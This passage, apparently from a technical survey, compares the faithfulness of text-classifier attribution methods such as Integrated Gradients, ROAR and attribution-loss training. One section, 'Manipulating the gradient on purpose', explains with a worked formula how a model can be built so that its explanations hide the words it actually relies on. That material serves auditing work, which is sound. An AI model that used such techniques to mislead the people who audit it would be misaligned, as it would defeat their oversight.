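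| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the gradient norm found the planted tokens almost every time. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB, where the texts are long. On the LSTM, it was the weakest of the five methods, and Input × Gradient, which did badly on BERT, was among the best. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

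A perfect result on the easiest rule didn't guarantee a good result on a harder one. Input × Gradient found every planted token under the single-token rule on the LSTM, but its precision was 0.35 under the token-in-context rule on IMDB.

### How the settings change Integrated Gradients

Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. On BERT, it clearly helped only with the token-in-context shortcut, when the researchers explained the probability using a mask baseline. The small overall effect fits Chan and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores level off after about 50 steps.

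The choice of baseline mattered more. On BERT, a mask baseline raised single-token precision from 0.43 to 0.80, while a padding baseline lowered precision for ordered pairs from 0.43 to 0.20. Masks also did better in Enguehard's experiments, although Aghababaei and colleagues (2025) found them slightly worse than other baselines on a RoBERTa model. The choice of output mattered too. With a mask baseline, explaining the probability instead of the raw score reduced single-token precision on BERT from 0.80 to 0.52.

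With a zero baseline, BERT's Integrated Gradients results for 100 and 1,000 steps matched those of Input × Gradient, which amounts to a single step. Bastings and colleagues report this without explaining it, but BERT's architecture may be the reason. BERT normalises each token's vector before its first layer, which cancels any change in the vector's overall scale. If the researchers scaled the whole vector, including the part that encodes position, the classifier received practically the same input at every step, so more steps could hardly change the ranking. Scaling a single token's vector wouldn't change the output either, so the dot product of that vector and its gradient would be close to zero, and tiny numerical errors could decide the ranking.

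The same normalisation also affects token scores computed as the mean of the gradient. It cancels any constant added to every number in the token's vector, so the gradient's components add up to zero, apart from numerical error. On BERT, the mean gradient's precision was only 0.34 to 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think such settings explain why another team, which averaged gradients and Integrated Gradients scores, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

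Precision doesn't measure how far down the ranking a missed token is. For the token-in-context shortcut on IMDB with BERT, a developer would have to read the top 2 tokens on average to find both planted tokens using the gradient norm, 110 using Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline, and 213 using Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

The test favours the gradient norm because the planted tokens always support the predicted label, so the norm loses nothing by discarding signs. The planted tokens also decide the label completely, whereas most words in a real review only shift its probability. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

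### Masking and retraining

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider planted rules the most valid of the earlier tests, but object that a model may behave quite differently on texts with a planted rule than on texts without one. Their own test needs no planted tokens and extends ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced for images in 2019. ROAR removes the features that an algorithm ranks highest, trains a new model on what remains, and compares its performance with that of a model trained after random removal. Because the new model has learned from inputs with gaps, a drop in performance should reflect lost information.

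ROAR has trouble with redundant words. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", an algorithm might correctly report that the model relies on "great". With "great" masked, the new model can learn the sentiment from "liked", so its performance barely falls and the algorithm looks unfaithful. Recursive ROAR, the version by Madsen and colleagues, computes new scores after each round of training:

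1. Train a model and score every token.
2. Replace the top 10 per cent of tokens in each text with the mask token.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and score the remaining tokens again.
4. Mask another 10 per cent, and repeat until every token is masked.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen tokens and compare the two performance curves.

After the first round, "liked" should score highest and be removed in the next. The researchers checked this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information. Recursive ROAR, unlike ordinary ROAR, matched the curve for removing features in the correct order.

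They summarise each result as a percentage:

faithfulness = (area between the random curve and the algorithm's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked)

A score of 100 would mean that performance fell to its lowest level immediately. A score of zero means that the ranking was no better than random, and a negative score means that it was worse than random.

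The eight datasets include film reviews (SST and IMDB), hospital records (Anemia and Diabetes) and SNLI, which has the same task as e-SNLI. The other three are artificial question-answering tasks from bAbI that require one, two or three supporting sentences. The models were RoBERTa and an LSTM with attention. Integrated Gradients used 50 steps and a zero baseline. Each score is an average over five training runs.

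| Dataset | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, Input × Gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 18.2 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 57.9 | 53.4 | 26.1 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| SNLI | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | 18.7 | −13.9 |
| SST | 26.1 | 18.6 | 32.9 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 64.2 | 52.1 | 48.2 | 66.1 | 59.1 |
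| bAbI, two sentences | 57.8 | 48.1 | 42.0 | 66.3 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | 73.0 | 25.9 |

Integrated Gradients, computed with fifty gradients, beat a single gradient on only three of the eight datasets for each model. With both models, it had a clear advantage on film reviews but was the worst of the three gradient-based algorithms on the bAbI tasks. Some of the other differences are uncertain. For RoBERTa on Anemia, for instance, the 95 per cent intervals were roughly 4 to 30 for the gradient norm and 6 to 24 for Integrated Gradients.

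On the LSTM, attention weights scored highest on five of the eight datasets, although they need no backward pass. This goes against the earlier findings that attention is unfaithful. The result is little evidence about transformers, because the researchers didn't test RoBERTa's attention, which is spread over many layers and has no single obvious score per word.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that the extra computation for Integrated Gradients is rarely worthwhile. For RoBERTa on IMDB, they list running times of 2 hours 10 minutes for Integrated Gradients and 10 minutes for the gradient norm. Integrated Gradients took about two thirds of the study's computing time. Their conclusion about the extra computation holds for the bAbI tasks, but a developer with a sentiment classifier would have some reason to run the additional steps.

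The procedure can also leak the answer, because the scores explain the correct label. It masks "bad" in negative reviews, where the word gets a high score, but may leave it in positive reviews, where a phrase like "not bad at all" may give it a low score. The next model can then learn that a visible "bad" indicates a positive review, and its performance may rise as the procedure masks more words. Madsen and colleagues saw such rises for RoBERTa on the hardest bAbI task, so the score of −27.9 may be too low. They argue that leakage can make an algorithm look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

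More fundamentally, retraining replaces the model under study, so the scores describe a different model. If the original classifier ignored "ending", a new one trained after a few rounds of masking may learn to use it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their test can evaluate a type of model on a task but not a particular trained classifier. The Steerling-8B paper cites evidence that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input, so substituting one for the other is risky.

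*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the substitution by including masked texts when the classifier is first trained on its task. The same model can then process a text at every stage of masking. The test still recomputes the scores after each stage and compares the result with random masking. It also checks that the masked text resembles the training data. By the same logic, the paper argues that deletion is a valid attribution algorithm only for models trained in this way. But developers must choose this training in advance, so the method can't determine whether an existing, ordinary classifier's rationales are faithful.

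### Rating methods on five properties

The five properties on which Atanasova and colleagues rated each method in 2020 were:

- agreement with the words that people marked;
- how well the scores predict the model's confidence;
- faithfulness, measured by the fall in performance as masks replace the top-ranked words in steps of 10 per cent;
- consistency across models, meaning that two models with similar internal activations get similar scores for the same text;
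- consistency across texts, meaning that two texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar scores.

The faithfulness rating is open to the usual objection, because the test masks words without retraining the model. The two consistency ratings avoid this objection because they leave the texts intact. The comparison across models used untrained copies as well as copies trained from different random starting points, so that some pairs would be similar and others very different. However, it averaged the activations across layers and neurons, which is a crude way to measure how similarly two models reach their predictions.

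The study covered e-SNLI, film reviews and tweets. The table gives the mean of the paper's overall scores for these three datasets. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative values when it passes backwards through a ReLU. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from a limited number of random word combinations.

| Method | BERT | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
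| Input × Gradient, norm | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Gradient norm | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation, norm | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Input × Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Three gradient methods lead on all three architectures when the researchers take the norm, and they differ little from one another. The study didn't include Integrated Gradients. Its results support the planted-token finding that a single gradient can work well on BERT, but they conflict with the planted-token result for the LSTM, where the gradient norm often missed one of the two planted tokens.

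LIME, Shapley sampling and deletion took considerably longer to compute than the gradient methods and were better only at predicting the model's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues expected this advantage, since the three methods calculate their scores from changes in the model's output.

### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on every attribution algorithm that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

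The theorem concerns what the scores reveal about small changes to the input. Take a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0), whatever happens in between. Here are three models with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

| Model | Behaviour | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily throughout | 1 | Output rises |
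| B | Rises to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls steadily | 1 | Output falls |
| C | Rises to 1 at x = 0.8, then stays flat | 1 | No change |

Someone who sees only the score of 1 can't tell which model produced it. The proof extends this construction to many features and shows how to build a model that combines any score with any behaviour near the input.

The result from Bilodeau and colleagues needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously within some range around its actual value, and the baseline must lie outside that range. Embeddings meet this condition if the range is small. Second, the set of possible models must be varied enough to include models that combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues consider this a mild requirement that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. Linear models don't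 satisfy it, and most attribution algorithms explain them correctly.

Suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst possible model. The theorem states:

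specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem covers any decision based on the scores, including those that take norms or set thresholds. A positive score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that increasing the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, although scores are commonly read in these ways.

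The plain gradient can detect whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in a feature. In the table, it would be positive for model A, negative for B and zero for C. Integrated Gradients fails at this even for tiny changes, because its scores also depend on how the model behaves near the baseline, far from the input. Model C is the saturation example from earlier, where a gradient of zero was the wrong answer because we were asking how the output differed from the baseline.

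A rationale, too, usually concerns whether a word is present, and removing a word is a larger change than the theorem covers. With one feature, the score of 1 is exactly the effect of moving that feature to the baseline. Completeness doesn't guarantee that each word's score equals its own effect when there are several, as in the earlier "not good" example.

The guarantee also concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues respond with a proof and experiments. For the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random, they prove that, under a condition on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the functions. They also trained networks on tabular data and images, but not on text, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range to get correct answers for comparison. Integrated Gradients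 and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, performed close to chance at finding which direction of change raised the output and which features the output was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on the simpler tables, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

They advise defining the question and then querying the model directly. Replacing "charles" with 20 other names in the earlier question about basketball players takes 21 forward passes, which is less computation than 50 steps of Integrated Gradients, and every altered question is still an ordinary sentence. But the developer has to suspect the name first, and an attribution may prompt that suspicion.

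### Manipulating the gradient on purpose

Someone who controls a model can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Danish Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them. Junlin Wang and colleagues (2020) manipulated gradients in a similar way, by merging text models with a second network that dominated the gradients but hardly affected the predictions. They trained this network to make the gradients point to irrelevant words, such as stop words, in sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question answering.

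A small example shows how this is possible. Let w stand for "wonderful" and f for "film", with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and suppose the honest classifier is F = w. Now add a tiny, rapidly changing term:

F = w + 0.001 × sin(2000(f − w))

The new term never changes the output by more than 0.001. But when both words are present, its gradient is 2 for "film" and −2 for "wonderful". Input × Gradient therefore scores "film" at 2 and "wonderful" at −1, and the gradient norm also ranks "film" first.

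Integrated Gradients gives the same scores because w and f stay equal along the straight line from a zero baseline, so the gradient is the same at every step. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the convergence gap is zero, so neither check would reveal the manipulation. Deleting words would reveal it, because removing "film" changes the output by at most 0.001, while removing "wonderful" changes it by about 1.

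Madsen, Meade and colleagues object to drawing conclusions about attention from models trained to deceive, because these are no longer the standard models people want to explain. The objection applies equally to gradients. A manipulated classifier doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading gradients, but it matters to an auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide.

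## Training a model so that its attributions become better rationales

Junlin Wang and colleagues used training to make gradients misleading, but developers can also use it to try to make rationales better. They add a second term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = task loss + λ × attribution loss

The task loss penalises wrong predictions, the attribution loss penalises poor rationales, and λ sets the weight of the attribution loss. The attribution algorithm has no parameters, so the attribution loss can only change the task model's parameters, which also produce the predictions.

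"Not good" shows how the two aims can conflict. Let w be the strength of the negation, so that F = g − wng. With w = 2, the output for "not good" is −1 and Integrated Gradients gives "good" a score of 1 − w/2 = 0. Suppose the developer thinks "good" should count as positive evidence and wants it to score 0.5. This requires w = 1, which makes the output for "not good" 0 instead of negative.

### The gradient of a gradient

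Attribution scores are built from gradients at the embeddings, and training needs to know how these scores change with the parameters. This takes a second derivative. For Input × Gradient, with a target score tᵢ for each token and a squared penalty, the chain is:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ f(x)

attribution loss = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

gradient of the attribution loss = Σᵢ 2(aᵢ − tᵢ) × xᵢ · ∂(∇ᵢ f(x))/∂θ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters other than the embeddings. The last factor contains the derivative of each embedding gradient with respect to each parameter. For the seven-token review and the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, it has 5,376 × 110 million, or roughly 590 billion, entries. Software avoids writing them out by combining the embedding gradients into the single number that the loss needs, then running another backward pass from that number through both the forward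 pass and the first backward pass.

A forward pass and a backward pass to the embeddings together take about as much computation as two forward passes. Differentiating through both takes about as much as four more. One attribution step in training therefore requires the computation of about six forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary training step.

With m steps, the score is an average over the points zₖ on the path, and so is its derivative:

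∂aᵢ/∂θ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂(∇ᵢ f(zₖ))/∂θ

With 50 steps, training on Integrated Gradients attributions takes about as much computation per text as 300 forward passes, a hundred times as much as ordinary training. Memory use also grows, because differentiating a second time requires storing the intermediate values of every forward and backward pass. For a text of 512 tokens, BERT's attention weights alone take 7.5 gigabytes over 50 steps. Storing the gradients at those weights doubles this to 15 gigabytes, and a batch of 32 such texts would need about 480 gigabytes.

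A program can use less memory by first computing the scores without storing anything, then going through the steps again in small groups and adding up their contributions. This works because only the factor 2(aᵢ − tᵢ) depends on the finished score, and the rest is a sum over steps. It takes about a third more computation.

A further problem with piecewise linear networks is that part of the second derivative is missing. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner. For example, a single unit ReLU(wx + b) with w = 1 and b = −0.5 switches on halfway along the path from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, and Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 0.5. Raising b to −0.4 would switch the unit on earlier and raise the score to 0.6. But each sampled gradient equals either w or 0, and neither depends on b, so the computed derivative with respect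 to b is zero. Adding steps makes the score more accurate but does not correct this derivative. Training can still change the score through w, although the computed derivative with respect to w is only half its true value in this example. A unit that stays off along the whole path contributes no gradient to training.

This is less of a problem for BERT because it uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Developers of ReLU networks can replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, but then they are training a slightly different network.

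### Selection passes no gradient

A loss can also depend on the selected words instead of the scores. Suppose the scores are 0.50 for "wonderful", 0.45 for "ending" and 0.40 for "slow", and the cutting rule keeps two words. Raising "slow" to 0.44 changes nothing, while raising it to 0.46 swaps it in for "ending". The selection is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the swap, so its derivative never indicates which way to move the scores. There are several ways around this:

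- A soft mask multiplies each embedding by a number between 0 and 1, such as σ((score − threshold)/T), where σ is an S-shaped function. For a score 0.2 above the threshold, T = 0.1 gives a mask of 0.88 and a usable gradient. T = 0.01 gives practically 1, which is close to real selection, but the gradient almost vanishes.
- A straight-through estimator uses the real selection in the forward pass and the soft mask's gradient in the backward pass. The model sees complete words, but the gradient belongs to a different function.
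- Random selection turns the scores into probabilities and draws words from them. Reinforcement learning then makes selections with a low loss more likely. The reparameterisation trick instead writes a softened draw as a function of the scores and some separate random noise, so that a gradient can pass through.
- The simplest option treats the selected words as fixed and trains the task model to respond to them differently.

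Chan and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning and reparameterisation make training unstable and hurt task performance. With an attribution algorithm, the first three options also require second derivatives if the gradient flows through the scores into the task model, but holding the words fixed avoids them.

### Penalising the scores of chosen words

In 2017, Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez penalised a model's gradients at features that people had marked as irrelevant. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, applied the idea to Integrated Gradients to correct a fault in their toxicity classifier. The classifier gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" 0.085, and most of the attribution was on "gay".

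They used the squared penalty above with a target of 0 for a list of identity terms, and left all other words unpenalised. They set λ to 1,000,000, so a score of 0.01 on one identity term adds 100 to the loss, while a predicted probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7. By completeness, lowering the score of "gay" must either lower the predicted toxicity or raise the scores of other words.

The classifier was a small convolutional network, trained on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, of which 9.7 per cent were toxic. The researchers also tested it on template sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and "I hate [identity]", filled in with each identity term. AUC is the probability that a toxic sentence gets a higher score than a harmless one. The false-positive gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity term's false-positive rate and the overall rate,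 and the false-negative gap is the same sum for false-negative rates. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Training | F1, Wikipedia comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| One token replaces all identity terms | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
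| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Attribution penalty, added after ordinary training | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The penalty lowered the average score of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.000. This alone would prove little, since a word can have a score of zero and still affect the output, as "good" does in "not good". The templates are better evidence because they test the model's behaviour, and on them the two gaps almost disappeared. The model now gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.141 and "I am straight" one of 0.144. Performance on the original comments didn't suffer, although the gain in F1 is small and the paper reports the spread between runs only as a maximum variance.

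Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier now also ignores identity terms used as insults, and that a person has to supply the list of terms. The method therefore corrects a fault that the developer already knows about. The templates may also contain biases.

They also tried the reverse, setting a target of 1 for each word on a list of toxic words when training data was scarce. With 5 per cent of the data, the average score of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, and accuracy improved considerably with either 1 or 5 per cent of the data. But at those sizes a simple rule that flags any comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier. The target also conflicts with completeness. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so two toxic words in a comment can both score 1 only if the other words' scores add up to −1 or less.

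The penalty needs second derivatives. Liu and Avci reduced the work by treating the points on the path as constants, so the penalty doesn't update the embeddings directly, though the task loss still does. In the ordinary classifier, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words. After training with the penalty, the nearest was the padding token. Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 30 minutes with 50 steps and 6 minutes with 10. That is less than the hundredfold increase estimated above, probably because ordinary training of such a small network leaves most of the GPU idle.

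Integrated Gradients is not differentiable everywhere with respect to the parameters of Liu and Avci's network, although they chose it partly because they consider it so. The network's max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value and switches abruptly when another value overtakes it. The computed derivative misses the effect of these switches, as it does with ReLU.

### One random point per training step

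Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, made such penalties much cheaper by spreading the integral over the whole of training. Their method, expected gradients, also replaces the single baseline with the average over all training examples:

expected gradientᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the training data and positions α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines. During training, the program can draw just one baseline and one position for each example, and it can take the baseline from the same batch to avoid loading extra data.

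This still needs second derivatives, but at only one point. By the estimate above, a training step then takes about three times as much computation, instead of a hundred times, but each score is very noisy. In "not good", with an all-zero baseline, the gradient for "good" is 0.8 at α = 0.1 and −0.8 at α = 0.9, while the true score is 0. Erion and colleagues argue that the noise averages out over many training examples.

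That is only partly true for a squared penalty like Liu and Avci's. The average penalty from single draws is:

(true score − target)² + variance of the draws

For "good", the true score of 0 matches a target of 0, but the draws have a variance of ⅓, so the penalty averages ⅓ instead of 0. Training can reduce this penalty by making the gradient vary less along the path, which in this example means weakening the effect of "not" on "good". As a side effect, one-draw training favours models in which words interact less.

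The main experiments covered images, gene activity and medical records, but not text. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the researchers penalised differences between the attribution scores of neighbouring pixels. The resulting classifier was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one on very noisy images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 0.93 to 0.85. The researchers had chosen the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10 per cent of the original. With a limit of 1 per cent, the gain in robustness was modest.

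They also found that a model can lower the penalty without improving. For example, dividing all the raw class scores by 1,000 shrinks every attribution and every difference between neighbours without changing which class scores highest. They therefore divided each set of pixel attributions by its standard deviation before computing the penalty.

In the experiment on leukaemia drugs, the penalty encouraged genes that work together, according to a published network of gene interactions, to have similar attributions. This improved predictions of how well a drug would work for new patients. As a control, randomising the network's connections removed the improvement, so the improvement came from the biological knowledge. Applying the same penalty to plain gradients didn't help significantly either.

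### Masking words that have small gradients

Saliency-guided training avoids second derivatives. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, start from the idea that irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero. For text, each training step works as follows:

1. Run the model and compute the gradient at each embedding.
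2. Add up the components of each word's gradient and rank the words.
3. Replace each of the k lowest-ranked words with the last high-ranked word before it. If "slow", "wonderful" and "ending" rank highest, "slow film with a wonderful ending" becomes "slow slow slow slow wonderful ending".
4. Run the model on the altered text x̃ and update the parameters to reduce the loss.

total loss = task loss + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))

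KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they match. If the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.70 on the altered one, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12.

The gradient in step 1 only determines which words to replace. The update treats the altered text as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. Memory use doubles, and on CIFAR-10 an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24. Training also needed a few extra epochs, so it took about 155 minutes in total instead of 47.

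The loss doesn't penalise the gradients directly. Ismail and colleagues expect a model that gives similar outputs for both texts to learn small gradients for irrelevant words, but the outputs at two points can be similar even if the gradients there are large. Step 2 would also work badly on BERT, because its normalisation makes the components of a word's gradient add up to almost zero.

The paper's text experiments used LSTMs and the ERASER scores. These are the scores for Integrated Gradients, averaged over five runs, and the paper's scores for randomly ranked words.

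| Dataset and score | Ordinary training | Saliency-guided training | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.265 | 0.306 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.294 |
| FEVER, comprehensiveness | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| FEVER, sufficiency | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI, comprehensiveness | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI, sufficiency | 0.461 | 0.419 | 0.366 |

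Only the film reviews show a clear benefit. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against a source, removing words hardly affects the classifier. On e-SNLI, sufficiency improved but remained worse than for random words.

The training objective also closely resembles the sufficiency score, since both compare the output for the full text with the output for its top-ranked words. A classifier trained this way might handle any shortened text better, whichever words remain. The paper gives only one set of scores for random words, so it doesn't show whether training improved those scores too.

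Chan and colleagues tested saliency-guided training on a transformer, using three-step Integrated Gradients and five datasets. The training mainly improved sufficiency, which its objective closely resembles. Sufficiency improved on all five datasets, for example from 0.258 to 0.113 on SST, while comprehensiveness rose on two and fell on three.

### Training on the faithfulness scores

In UNIREX, Chan and colleagues train directly on both scores. UNIREX is a general framework, and the variant called AA-F combines an attribution algorithm (AA) with a faithfulness loss (F). It extracts a rationale r with Integrated Gradients, then adds two losses:

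comprehensiveness loss = max(−m, CE(x) − CE(x∖r)) + m

sufficiency loss = max(−m, CE(r) − CE(x)) + m

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Chan and colleagues use the correct label because the predicted label can change during training. The margin m, which can differ between the two losses, prevents training from continually lowering the loss by making the model ever more wrong about texts that lack the rationale.

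In the invented review, the probability of "positive" was 0.90 with the full text and 0.35 without "wonderful ending". The cross-entropies are 0.105 and 1.050, so with a margin of 1 the comprehensiveness loss is −0.945 + 1 = 0.055. Training computes both losses for several rationale lengths and averages them.

The top-k rule blocks the gradient, so AA-F treats the rationale as fixed and needs no second derivatives. But the model keeps changing during training, so every example needs a new attribution in every epoch. This is why Chan and colleagues used three steps instead of 50. e-SNLI has 549,309 training examples. If each attribution takes as long as it does for an SST sentence, and the published times are in seconds, the attributions alone would take about six days over ten epochs with 50 steps, or 12 hours with three.

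AA-F improved both scores on all five datasets. The last two columns give accuracy for SST and CoS-E (a set of common-sense questions) and F1 for the other three.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, untrained | Comprehensiveness, AA-F | Sufficiency, untrained | Sufficiency, AA-F | Task score, untrained | Task score, AA-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.119 | 0.292 | 0.258 | 0.171 | 93.81 | 92.97 |
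| Film reviews | 0.134 | 0.505 | 0.219 | 0.122 | 95.33 | 93.33 |
| CoS-E | 0.216 | 0.297 | 0.378 | 0.286 | 63.56 | 63.58 |
| MultiRC | 0.162 | 0.505 | 0.222 | −0.071 | 69.80 | 66.17 |
| e-SNLI | 0.308 | 0.330 | 0.414 | 0.383 | 90.78 | 90.31 |

"Untrained" means the classifier had only its ordinary training. The task score fell on four datasets, though by less than one point on SST and e-SNLI.

The comparison with three-step attribution overstates the benefit of AA-F. On SST, an ordinary classifier with 50 steps reached 0.265 and 0.199, so extra steps alone provide most of the improvement without any loss of accuracy. The remaining differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. AA-F's advantage is speed, since it uses only three steps to explain a prediction.

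Training might have made the gradients steadier along the path, which would make the three-step approximation more accurate. The convergence gap could help test this, but the paper lists the same gap and standard deviation, 8.07 ± 1.47, for both the ordinary classifier and the AA-F one. These are different models, so one figure was probably copied from the other.

Chan and colleagues also tried to train a model so that its Integrated Gradients scores matched words that people had marked, using a loss that has to pass through the attribution formula. This didn't work. On SST, agreement with the marked words (AUPRC) was 47.6, compared with 48.1 for AA-F and 49.9 without any such training. Liu and Avci had only trained a model to give a fixed list of words a score of zero. Matching human rationales requires a different pattern of scores for each sentence, and adjusting the task model's parameters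 is a very indirect way to produce it.

### Training on random words

A control experiment on SST helps show what AA-F training does. Chan and colleagues kept the same losses but replaced the attribution scores with random scores, the words people had marked, or the words people had left unmarked. The values after ± are standard deviations over training runs.

| Source of the rationale | Faithfulness training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
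|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | No | 0.119 ± 0.009 | 0.258 ± 0.031 | 93.81 ± 0.55 |
| Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | Yes | 0.292 ± 0.051 | 0.171 ± 0.038 | 92.97 ± 0.44 |
| Random words | Yes | 0.171 ± 0.040 | 0.327 ± 0.050 | 94.05 ± 0.35 |
| Marked words | Yes | 0.232 ± 0.088 | 0.249 ± 0.021 | 93.81 ± 0.54 |
| Unmarked words | Yes | 0.242 ± 0.010 | 0.357 ± 0.019 | 93.47 ± 1.81 |

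After training, random words scored higher on comprehensiveness than Integrated Gradients did on the ordinary classifier (0.171 against 0.119), but worse on sufficiency (0.327 against 0.258). With only three runs each, neither difference is certain. Both are plausible, though, because random words carry no information about which words matter, and the classifier can lower the comprehensiveness loss by becoming less confident whenever any words are missing. This raises comprehensiveness but makes sufficiency worse, because the rationale alone is also an incomplete text.

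After training, the unmarked words, which people had judged not to support the label, scored twice as high on comprehensiveness as Integrated Gradients had on the ordinary classifier. A high comprehensiveness score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the rationale was well chosen. Sufficiency was harder to raise this way. Only Integrated Gradients clearly improved on the original 0.258, which suggests that AA-F did more than make the classifier sensitive to missing words.

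Chan and colleagues don't report how random words score on the ordinary classifier, so we can't use the table to separate the effect of training from the score that random words would have had without it.

### A better explanation or a different model?

AA-F training doesn't change the formula for Integrated Gradients, so any improvement comes from changing the model. This can be legitimate, because faithfulness is a match between a rationale and a model, and changing either can improve the match. If a company deploys the retrained classifier, its users need rationales for that classifier, not for the one it replaced. But the method doesn't help an auditor who has to explain an existing model.

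Even for the retrained classifier, the scores are weak evidence of faithfulness because the training optimised them. The classifier could learn to lose confidence when a text has a gap where a strong word would normally be, without relying more on that word in complete texts. An independent test, such as checking whether the algorithm finds planted tokens or replacing words with natural alternatives, would be more convincing, but Chan and colleagues measured the faithfulness of AA-F only with comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

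Comprehensiveness is also a questionable aim for training. A good classifier should still call "a wonderful film, and I loved the ending" positive after someone removes "wonderful". The comprehensiveness loss penalises this, so it discourages the model from using backup evidence such as "loved".

This may explain what happened when Chan and colleagues applied the SST classifiers to product and business reviews without retraining them.

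| Reviews and method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, no faithfulness training | 0.069 | 0.219 | 92.50 ± 2.07 |
| Yelp, AA-F | 0.138 | 0.126 | 83.93 ± 13.20 |
| Yelp, random words | 0.127 | 0.305 | 86.27 ± 7.88 |
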